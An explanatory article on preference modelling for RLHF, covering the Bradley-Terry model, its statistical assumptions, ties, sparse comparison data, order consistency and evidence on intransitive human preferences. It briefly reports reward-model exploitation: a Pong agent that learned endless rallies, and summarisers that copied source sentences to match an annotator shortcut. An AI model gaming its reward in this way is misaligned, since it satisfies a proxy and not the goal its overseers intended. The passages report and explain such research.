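# Preference models beyond Bradley-Terry: pairwise, multi-objective and distributional reward models

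## How human comparisons become a training signal

A preference model predicts which of two options a person will choose. Developers of large language models use preference models to train for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an answer is helpful or a poem is any good. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of texts, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce text that the second model scores highly. Most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a mid-twentieth-century formula that gives each text a single number and predicts choices from the difference between two numbers. This is a strong simplification, because a person's preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) or change with the circumstances, and different people can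 want different things. Researchers have built several alternatives that each relax part of the single-number assumption.

### From a prompt to a comparison

Some requests have no right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives the example of asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote rhyming couplets about a fish who finds endless wonders in a small round bowl. The other wrote about a fish with a three-second memory, for whom every lap of the bowl feels new. A reader may firmly prefer one poem but can't look up which is better, the way they could look up who the president of the United States is.

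The request is the prompt, and each poem is a response. Researchers call the language model in training the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. Before RLHF starts, developers have already trained the policy to predict text from the web and then trained it on example answers, so it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. They then sample two poems from it and show them to an annotator, who picks one. (The annotator may be a person or, these days, another language model.) Each comparison adds one row to the dataset, containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the reason for the choice. As Lambert points out, "chosen" doesn't mean good, since the annotator may have picked the less dreadful of two dreadful poems.

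InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.

### Why people compare and do not score

Marks out of ten show how much better one item is than another, as well as which is better, but people don't use the scale consistently. A rater has to remember what a 7 meant yesterday, and two raters have to mean the same thing by it. According to *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a study of how to evaluate chatbots, comparison avoids this problem because choosing the better of two dialogues is a local judgement that needs no standard across the whole set. Ratings can be made consistent, but this takes extra work. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes researchers who had collected image ratings over seven sessions and then had to run eight further experiments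 to bring the scores into line.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) measures how differently annotators use a rating scale, using aesthetic judgements that they made both by scoring and by comparison. When they scored items one at a time from 1 to 5, one annotator's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Some gave an extreme score (a 1 or a 5) 10% of the time and others up to 81% of the time. The annotators' rankings agreed somewhat more under comparison. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92 under comparison and between 0.71 and 0.87 under scoring, though these ranges overlap considerably. The larger problem was how differently the annotators used the scale, which comparison avoids because it doesn't ask for a number.

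Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, who first applied the method to language models, reached the same view by trial and error. Their 2019 paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, reports in a footnote that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers on synthetic tasks. Two years earlier, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of signal on simulated robots and Atari games. Learning from comparisons worked much better for the robots, and neither signal was consistently better on the games. That test used exact scores from the simulator, though, so it is evidence about which signal is easier for a machine to learn from, not about which one people give more reliably.

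Another reason to collect comparisons is that comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the statistics behind the method. Nearly all annotators can pick the better of two goldfish poems, even though few could write a good one on demand.

People often disagree about which response is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), researchers compared summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with one another only 73% of the time, even though the task had a fairly clear purpose and detailed instructions. Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts and agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They suggest that such questions have no unambiguous right answer, especially when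 the texts are similar. A sensible model of data like this therefore predicts a preference probability, which is the chance that response A is chosen over response B for a given prompt.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The formula is older than language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 with a "playing strength" for each competitor. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Each strength is a positive number, and a competitor's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both competitors' strengths, so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players is used to estimate who will win.

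For language models it is handier to work with the logarithm of the strength, which can be any number, positive or negative. This is the reward, written r. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, a large positive difference gives nearly 100%, and a large negative one gives nearly 0%.

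Suppose three goldfish poems A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

| Comparison | Difference in reward | Odds | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| A over C | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

The rewards are related to the odds column through a logarithm. A preference probability of 73% means 73 wins for every 27 losses, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. This is the log-odds of the preference probability, or preference score, and in the Bradley-Terry model it equals the difference between the two rewards. A score of zero means an even split. Unlike probabilities, preference scores add up along a chain of comparisons, so a score of 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C gives 2 for A over C. Once annotators have compared A with B and B with C, the model therefore predicts how A will fare against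 C, even if no annotator has compared them directly. Much of the case against Bradley-Terry depends on whether that prediction is right.

In the Bradley-Terry model, only the differences between rewards affect the predicted preferences. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish the two sets. Because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. The data therefore can't show whether a poem with a reward of 2 answers its prompt better than a gift suggestion with a reward of 1 answers a different one. In practice, researchers choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. Multiplying the rewards by a constant greater than 1 does change the predictions. Doubling 2, 1 and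 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability that the higher-reward response is preferred from 73% to 88% for neighbours and from 88% to 98% for the outer pair.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a model that learns from human judgements to score responses. To build one, developers usually take a language model that already reads text well and replace its last layer, the part that predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number. The number for a given prompt and response is r. Training adjusts the model so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, which amounts to making this loss small on average:

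loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the earlier example, poems A and B have rewards of 2 and 1, so the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen and B a 27% chance. The loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31, if the annotator chooses A, and 1.31 if the annotator chooses B. Each training step shifts the gap between the rewards in favour of the chosen poem, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the other poem. That probability is 0.27 when A is chosen and 0.73 when B is chosen, so a less expected choice changes the rewards more. If a hundred annotators judge the pair and 73 choose A, the gap stops changing at about 1, where the updates in the two directions cancel.

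Ziegler and colleagues used a version of this loss for choices among four responses. Stiennon and colleagues used the two-response version above, which is now standard. Lambert says most developers train for only one pass through the data because reward models overfit easily.

### Using the reward

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. For example, the policy writes 16 goldfish poems, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, and only the order of the scores matters. Each answer the user sees takes 16 times as much compute to generate.

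Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes a poem, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring poems become more likely. Developers don't let it chase the score freely, though. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and responses, is:

r(response) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

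The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the starting model wrote poems A, B and C a third of the time each, β = 1 would raise A to 67% and lower C to 9%. With β = 0.5, A would rise to 87%. As β approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 100%.

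Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a single kind of answer. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem with reliability in the video game Pong. When they fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies. They addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons as the agent changed.

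That 2017 work was the first to show that comparisons could train large neural networks with a practical amount of human effort. Annotators watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, OpenAI's GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons they trained it to continue passages from books in a chosen style, and people preferred the result to the untrained model's text 86% of the time. Their summarising models were less successful and mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The annotators may have used copying as a quick check for accuracy, in which case the reward model had learned their shortcut. A year later Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their annotators much more closely. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters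 beat human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times larger that had only imitated such summaries did so in 43%. InstructGPT followed in 2022, and then ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in the same way.

### Tasks with an answer to check

Training on mathematics and code doesn't require most of this process. Software can compare a response to 17 × 24 with the correct answer, 408, or run a sorting function on test cases. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that Lambert and colleagues coined in 2024. It accounts for a growing share of the work on leading models, but it has not displaced preference training. The final stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model known for its use of verifiable rewards, combined them with reward models for general preferences.

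A single prompt can mix both kinds of task. One of Lambert's examples is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the first letter of each sentence but not whether the poem is charming.

Disagreement also means different things in the two kinds of task. An annotator who thinks 17 × 24 is 398 has made a mistake, and that label should be thrown out. But two annotators can pick different poems without either being wrong, because one likes rhyme and the other likes the joke about fish memory. The same is true of advice on a gift for a colleague, where one adviser considers the budget and another considers what the colleague would never buy for themselves. A comparison on which informed people disagree for reasons other than error is a contested preference, and the Bradley-Terry loss treats it the same way as a misclick.

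Three kinds of model go beyond giving each response a single score. A pairwise preference model takes two responses together and predicts which one will be preferred without scoring each one separately, so it can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A multi-objective reward model gives each response separate scores for named qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, which are weighted in a separate step. A distributional reward model outputs a probability distribution over rewards, so it can distinguish a poem that everybody finds passable from one that half its readers love and half hate.

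## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and what training needs

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from an account of how people choose, which Sun, Shen and Ton explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). The account assumes that every response to a prompt has a true utility, a fixed number that is the same for everybody. An annotator perceives that number plus a personal bias, which can differ between responses, and chooses the response with the higher total.

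Say poem A has a utility of 2 and poem B has a utility of 1. An annotator with a soft spot for jokes about fish memory adds 0.8 to B and takes 0.5 off A, which makes it 1.5 against 1.8, and chooses B. Another annotator has no strong leanings and chooses A. Neither of them chooses at random. The outcome is uncertain only because nobody knows in advance which annotator will get the pair. A wins whenever the annotator's extra liking for B is smaller than A's lead in utility:

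bias(B) − bias(A) < r(A) − r(B)

How often that happens depends on how the difference in biases varies across annotators. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that this difference follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. A quantity with this distribution falls below t with probability sigmoid(t), so A wins with probability sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

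With three responses, the bias differences can't all be logistic if the difference between A and B is independent of the difference between B and C. The difference between A and C is the sum of those two, and the sum of two independent logistic quantities isn't logistic. All three differences are logistic if each response's bias is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution with the same scale, because the difference between two such draws is logistic. The Gumbel distribution describes the largest of many random quantities, such as the highest flood of the year. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts a psychological reason for using it. If a reader's reaction to a poem is the strongest of many small impressions, the reactions follow a Gumbel distribution or one of two closely related distributions, and all three lead to Bradley-Terry.

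If the reaction is the average of those impressions, it follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution instead. This gives psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, in which the preference probability is Φ(r(A) − r(B)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data about equally well. If a one-step difference in utility gives a preference probability of 73% under both, a two-step difference gives 88% under Bradley-Terry and 89% under Thurstone. The models differ substantially only at the extremes. At five steps, the weaker response wins about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once in 1,000 under Thurstone. The choice of curve therefore matters much less than the premises that both models share.

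### Consistent order, inconsistent odds

Those premises imply that everything relevant about a response fits on one scale, that preferences are transitive, that the log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons, that judgements of every response are equally noisy, and that there are no ties. Some of these assumptions can fail while others hold. For example, the log-odds can fail to add up even when preferences are transitive.

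Suppose annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time. If they actually do so 60% of the time, the order is still consistent, with A first, B second and C third, but the preference score for A over C is 0.4 instead of the 2 that the model predicts. This could happen if A and B share a rhyme scheme and B and C share a joke, so that annotators can easily see which is better done, while A and C have little in common and are hard to compare.

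Switching to Thurstone's curve wouldn't help. Any model in which the preference probability rises with the difference in utility satisfies what Fang and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two comparisons. Here that means at least 73%, so 60% is too low. A rate of 80% would satisfy this condition but still contradict Bradley-Terry.

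With 100 responses there are 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own preference probability, but Bradley-Terry has only 99 independent reward gaps with which to fit them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when the model can't fit the data exactly, the standard loss picks the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the example above, if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit predicts 61%, 61% and 72%, which gets the order right but matches none of the real probabilities. If nobody compares A with C, the fit reproduces both 73% figures exactly but predicts 88% for A over C, a pair on which people split 60 to 40. The rewards therefore depend partly on which pairs the developers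 collected.

The compromise can even reverse the order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which one player narrowly beats both others, and the second player beats the third by a wide margin. For example, A might win 55% of its games against B and 55% against C, while B wins 95% against C. A beats both others, yet the fitted rewards put B about 0.44 above A, which implies that B would beat A 61% of the time. This happens because the fit matches each player's total wins. If every pair plays 100 games, B's 95 wins against C bring its total to 140, compared with A's 110.

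Additivity can also fail when the noise is unequal. Suppose, in Thurstone's model, that readers all like poem B the same amount but vary widely, and equally, in how much they like A and C. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, A beats C only 81% of the time, whereas equal noise would give 89%. The utilities are still sound, but Bradley-Terry has no parameter for how much a poem divides readers.

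A good fit isn't always evidence for these premises either. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate sources, the data fit Bradley-Terry automatically. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the "chosen" source to its probability under the "rejected" source. For example, if developers have a strong model write all the chosen responses and a weak model write all the rejected ones, the fit will be excellent regardless of people's preferences.

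### Near-certain preferences

Log-odds have no upper limit. A preference probability of 99% corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, and 99.9% to a gap of 6.9. At 100%, no finite gap is large enough. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty meant to keep the policy close to its starting model then fails. The best policy weights each response by e^(r/β), so an infinite gap gives the losing response zero probability at any penalty strength β.

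That may be fine when everyone actually agrees, but an observed 100% is often an accident of small samples. If four in five people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time. With one annotator per pair, every observed preference is 100% one way or the other. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also object to the incentives. Log-odds reward the policy as much for raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.6% as for raising it from 50% to 73%, though the second improvement seems far more worthwhile.

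In practice, ordinary RLHF partly avoids this problem because developers regularise the reward model and stop training it early, so it never fits the data perfectly and the reward gaps stay finite. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. In place of the reward, it uses β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's probability. Under the same objective, DPO can therefore overfit in a way that an imperfectly fitted reward model would have prevented.

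Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself. This probability can't go above 1, so the penalty still has an effect when preferences are unanimous. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and everybody prefers A. With β = 1, the log-odds objective makes the policy write A every time, while IPO makes it write A 62% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises this to 99%, so β again determines how far the policy moves from the starting model. Their paper compares IPO with DPO on small artificial problems, so it doesn't show how much the difference matters for a large language model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) addresses the same drift towards certainty inside the reward model, with a regularising term that gets stronger as the predicted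 probability approaches 1.

### Ties

Annotators often can't separate two responses, but the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Developers mostly discard such pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Llama 3, whose developers removed pairs of similar responses before training with DPO. Other datasets record a winner anyway. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of answers about the choreographer Ninette de Valois that say nearly the same thing. GPT-4 scored both 8.5 for quality, but the dataset lists one as preferred.

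Statisticians worked out two extensions for ties decades ago. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that judges can't perceive small differences, so a response has to lead by more than a threshold α to win. The probability that A wins becomes sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) − α), the probability that B wins has the same form with the rewards swapped, and the rest is the probability of a tie. Davidson (1970) wanted to preserve the original odds between winning and losing, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Both models have one extra number that controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set it so that two equally good responses tie half the time. With those settings and a reward gap of 1, the three models predict the following (rounded):

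| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73% | none | 27% |
| Rao-Kupper | 48% | 42% | 11% |
| Davidson | 39% | 47% | 14% |

A is still 2.7 times as likely to win as B under Davidson's model. Under Rao and Kupper's model, A is 4.4 times as likely to win, because a threshold reduces the weaker response's chance of winning by a larger proportion.

Chen and colleagues built both formulas into DPO and tested them on translation and summarising. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse, which supports the habit of discarding them. Adding them to the two modified versions of DPO did not, and the policy stayed closer to its starting model. Guo and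 colleagues, who used a threshold like Rao and Kupper's, reported better results than DPO with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, even on data with no ties. Both groups derived their ties from scores or a model's own reward gaps rather than using ties that people had declared. The experiments therefore show that near-equal pairs can be useful in training, but not how well the formulas describe human indecision.

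Ties add information that the original model can't use. A 50% preference probability could mean that every reader is indifferent, or that half firmly prefer one poem and half the other. Recording ties separates the two cases, but neither extension can represent both. Each fixes a single tie rate for all pairs with equal rewards, which is half in the setup above, so no choice of rewards can fit a pair that divides readers but leaves nobody indifferent.

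### One comparison per response

Bradley-Terry works best when a few competitors meet often. Sun and colleagues give the example of a public arena where people compare answers from different language models. It had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. With that many comparisons, it is easy to estimate one number per model.

In a reward-modelling dataset the competitors are the individual responses, and each usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses give about N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes far more than that. The number has to grow at least in proportion to N log N, for much the same reason that sorting a list takes about that many comparisons. The pairs also usually have no responses in common. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, there is no way to tell from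 the data how A ranks against C, and fitting a separate score to each response would push each winner's score to infinity because it won its only comparison.

A reward model therefore has to learn which features of a text go with winning and use them to predict any text's score, rather than estimate a separate score for each response. Sports analysts do something similar when they rate a new team by its players and funding before its first match. The features come from a language model's embedding, which is its internal representation of the prompt and response, and the network learns to map them to a reward. Sun and colleagues prove that such a network's estimates converge on the true differences in reward as comparisons accumulate, provided that utility varies smoothly with the features and few pairs have a near-certain winner. The proof also assumes that the Bradley-Terry premises hold.

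Because features connect different prompts, the two responses in a pair don't have to answer the same prompt. In simulations, Sun and colleagues trained better reward models by comparing responses to different prompts, especially when the responses to any one prompt were very similar. Their annotator was another reward model, which scores all responses on one scale. It is unclear whether a person could sensibly say that a poem about a goldfish is better than a gift suggestion.

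Sparse data also can't directly contradict the model, because testing additivity or transitivity requires annotators to compare three responses with one another, which never happens in a dataset of isolated pairs. A reward model can predict held-out comparisons fairly well even if its implied 88% probability of preferring A over C is never checked.

### When only the order matters

In the best defence of Bradley-Terry, Sun and colleagues accept most of these points but argue that training a language model doesn't require accurate preference probabilities. If the purpose of the reward model is to find the best response, it only needs to put the responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. Best-of-N sampling, for example, picks the same response whether the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 or 50, 3 and −8. The shape of the noise then matters much less, because annotators only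 need to be right more often than not, and more often as the difference in utility grows. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees closely enough with such labels will also agree with the true order on most pairs.

Bradley-Terry is then one way to get the order right, and there are simpler ones. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, labelling the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0. They train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response, and use its log-odds as the reward. In effect, the classifier estimates how likely a response is to be preferred over a random alternative. Because it takes one response at a time, any off-the-shelf classification method will work, including decision trees.

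They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six base models (three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without fine-tuning) and two datasets of prompts, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. The number of comparisons ranged from 5,000 to 40,000, and the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Human data probably have a higher error rate than that. The 73% agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers would mean that about 16% of their labels were wrong, if all the disagreement came from independent errors at the same rate on every pair.

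Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, because the gaps determine how far the policy moves. With β = 1, rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 would raise the probability of the best of three equally likely poems to only 37%, against 67% for rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The gaps also affect how fast the policy learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even with a reward model that ranks responses perfectly, training can be arbitrarily slow if the responses the policy is likely to write get nearly equal rewards. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those rewards, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, less accurate reward models sometimes produced better policies because their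 rewards were more spread out. Sun and colleagues tested only best-of-N sampling, where the size of the gaps has no effect.

The argument also requires annotators' accuracy to grow with the difference in utility, which a consistent order doesn't guarantee. In the game where A narrowly beats both rivals and B easily beats C, annotators are worse at telling A from C than B from C, even though A and C are further apart in the ranking. Both the classifier and Bradley-Terry wrongly rank B first, because B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 55%.

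Above all, the defence assumes that a correct order exists. The experiments had one by construction, because a "golden" reward model gave every response a single true score. The simulated annotators made errors at a rate given by the sigmoid of the score difference, which is the Bradley-Terry formula itself. Classifiers could beat Bradley-Terry even under these conditions, but the result doesn't show how either method handles people whose preferences don't come from such a score. If most people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, every ranking of the three poems contradicts at least one majority preference, so no reward can be order-consistent.

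## Intransitive preferences: what they are and how often they occur

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so researchers state the condition in terms of preference probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time each, A also beats C more than half the time. The earlier example, in which A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each but A beats C only 60% of the time, meets this condition but not strong stochastic transitivity. If A beat C only 40% of the time, the preferences would violate both conditions and form a cycle.

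Violating only the strong condition is less serious, because some reward can still put the responses in the right order. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no pair is exactly tied, a reward can agree with every majority preference if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. It also shows that any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves.

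There can be a best response even when preferences form a cycle. In one example, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the votes. A response that wins more than half of its comparisons against each other response is called a Condorcet winner. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle.

### A cycle made of consistent rankings

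Suppose three readers score three goldfish poems from 1 to 3:

| Poem | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Each reader has a consistent ranking. But B beats A by two votes to one (readers 2 and 3), C beats B (readers 1 and 3) and A beats C (readers 1 and 2). The ranking C, B, A agrees with two of these three majorities, and no ranking agrees with all three.

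If annotators like these compare every pair equally often, each poem wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other. When the rewards are equal, the gradients from each poem's wins and losses cancel, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three poems the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a model that predicts the true 67%. The fitted rewards would be the same if nobody could tell the three poems apart.

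The same table can describe one reader with three criteria, say rhyme, humour and originality. If this reader always picks the poem that wins on more criteria, they choose B over A, C over B and A over C every time. Bradley-Terry still gives the poems equal rewards and predicts a 50% chance of each choice, when the true figure is now 100%. A reader who added up the scores would be indifferent among the three poems.

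Cycles across criteria are easy to find. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models by majority rule across measures such as accuracy, running time and output length on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. In 51 of the subjects, at least three models form a cycle on some set of three measures. A subject counts if it has even one cycle among all the possible triples, so the figure doesn't show how common cycles are.

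### Changes of mind and chance

A cycle in the data can also arise by chance. Suppose Bradley-Terry is exactly right, the three poems have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and an annotator compares each pair once. The three choices will still form a cycle about 13% of the time, or 25% if the rewards are equal. Repeating the comparisons makes chance cycles rarer, but slowly when two poems have similar rewards. It takes about 2,400 judgements to distinguish a preference probability of 52% from an even split at the usual 5% significance level.

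One person can also produce a cycle by switching between consistent rankings. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine an adviser who chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her choices over the week combine into a cycle in the same way as the three readers' votes.

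When choices come from consistent rankings, the three preference probabilities in a cycle can't add up to more than 2, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three links. The adviser and the three readers are at this limit, with two-thirds on each link. If each link were 80%, the sum would be 2.4, and some of the individual choices would have to be cyclic.

The same limit can rule out preferences that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. No mixture of consistent rankings can produce these choices. The first two preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, a consistent person also prefers A to C, so the adviser would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity therefore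 does not reliably show whether a person's preferences are consistent at each moment.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for cycles within one person comes from Tversky (1969), *Intransitivity of Preferences*, which describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but doesn't trust small differences in test scores. If two candidates' IQs are within 3 points, the employer picks the more experienced one, and otherwise the one with the higher IQ. If three candidates have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and those with higher IQs have less experience, the employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third for their experience, but the third to the first for intelligence. An annotator who puts accuracy first but decides near-ties on style could form the same kind of cycle.

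To test whether people use such a rule, Tversky had Harvard students choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five, a to e. From a to e, the chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some students to choose the larger prize between neighbours but the better odds between a and e. He screened 18 students, kept the eight who tended to do this, and showed them each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions.

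Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. In an interview afterwards, another student described the predicted rule almost exactly but wasn't sure whether it could lead to intransitive choices.

In a second experiment, which was closer to judging text, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. None of the 15 students whom Tversky selected from 36 had noticed any cycles in their choices, but 31% of their triples were cyclic, compared with the 20% expected by chance from the best-fitting transitive preferences.

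Tversky's explanation is that people can compare options in two ways. They can add up the merits of each option and compare the totals, which always gives transitive preferences. Or they can go through the attributes one by one, turn each difference into an advantage for one option, and add up the advantages. Tversky proves that with three or more attributes, the second method guarantees transitivity only if each advantage is proportional to the difference. Ignoring small differences breaks this condition, and so does counting the attributes on which each option is better. Tversky expected people to use the first method when they see the options one at a time and the second when they see the attributes one at a time. An annotator with two responses on the screen could use either method.

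Tversky's experiments tested whether cycles could be produced reliably, and he didn't claim that they were common. The predicted pattern appeared less often when the gambles' chances of winning were further apart. Of 36 new students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, but only 6 did with the more widely spaced ones.

### Do consistent people explain the data?

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that Tversky's students, like the adviser, may have switched between consistent rankings. In a cycle of five, a ranking can agree with four of the five links, so a mixture of rankings can reach 80% on every link. The student with the striking cycle averaged 82%, and with 20 choices per pair, the excess over 80% could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Six of the eight students fell outside the limits for a mixture of rankings, but only one did so significantly. Tversky's statistical test was also faulty.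 Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that with the correct test, only one student significantly violated even weak stochastic transitivity.

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 other datasets that pooled choices across people. Only four significantly violated the limits, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, using the original gambles with updated prizes and two new sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting datasets, two showed significant violations, both from the same student.

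This shows only that consistent rankings could explain the choices. To reach nearly 80% on all five links, the student with the striking cycle would have had to switch about equally between five rankings. One of these is d, e, a, b, c, which puts the middle gamble last, below both the riskier and the safer ones. It is hard to see why anyone weighing prizes against odds would rank them like that. Tversky's explanation needs only one rule and some noise, and it correctly predicted the direction of the cycles. The tests can also miss real violations. In simulations, Regenwetter and colleagues detected an average of 77% of violations drawn at random, and cycles that barely exceed the limits are harder to detect.

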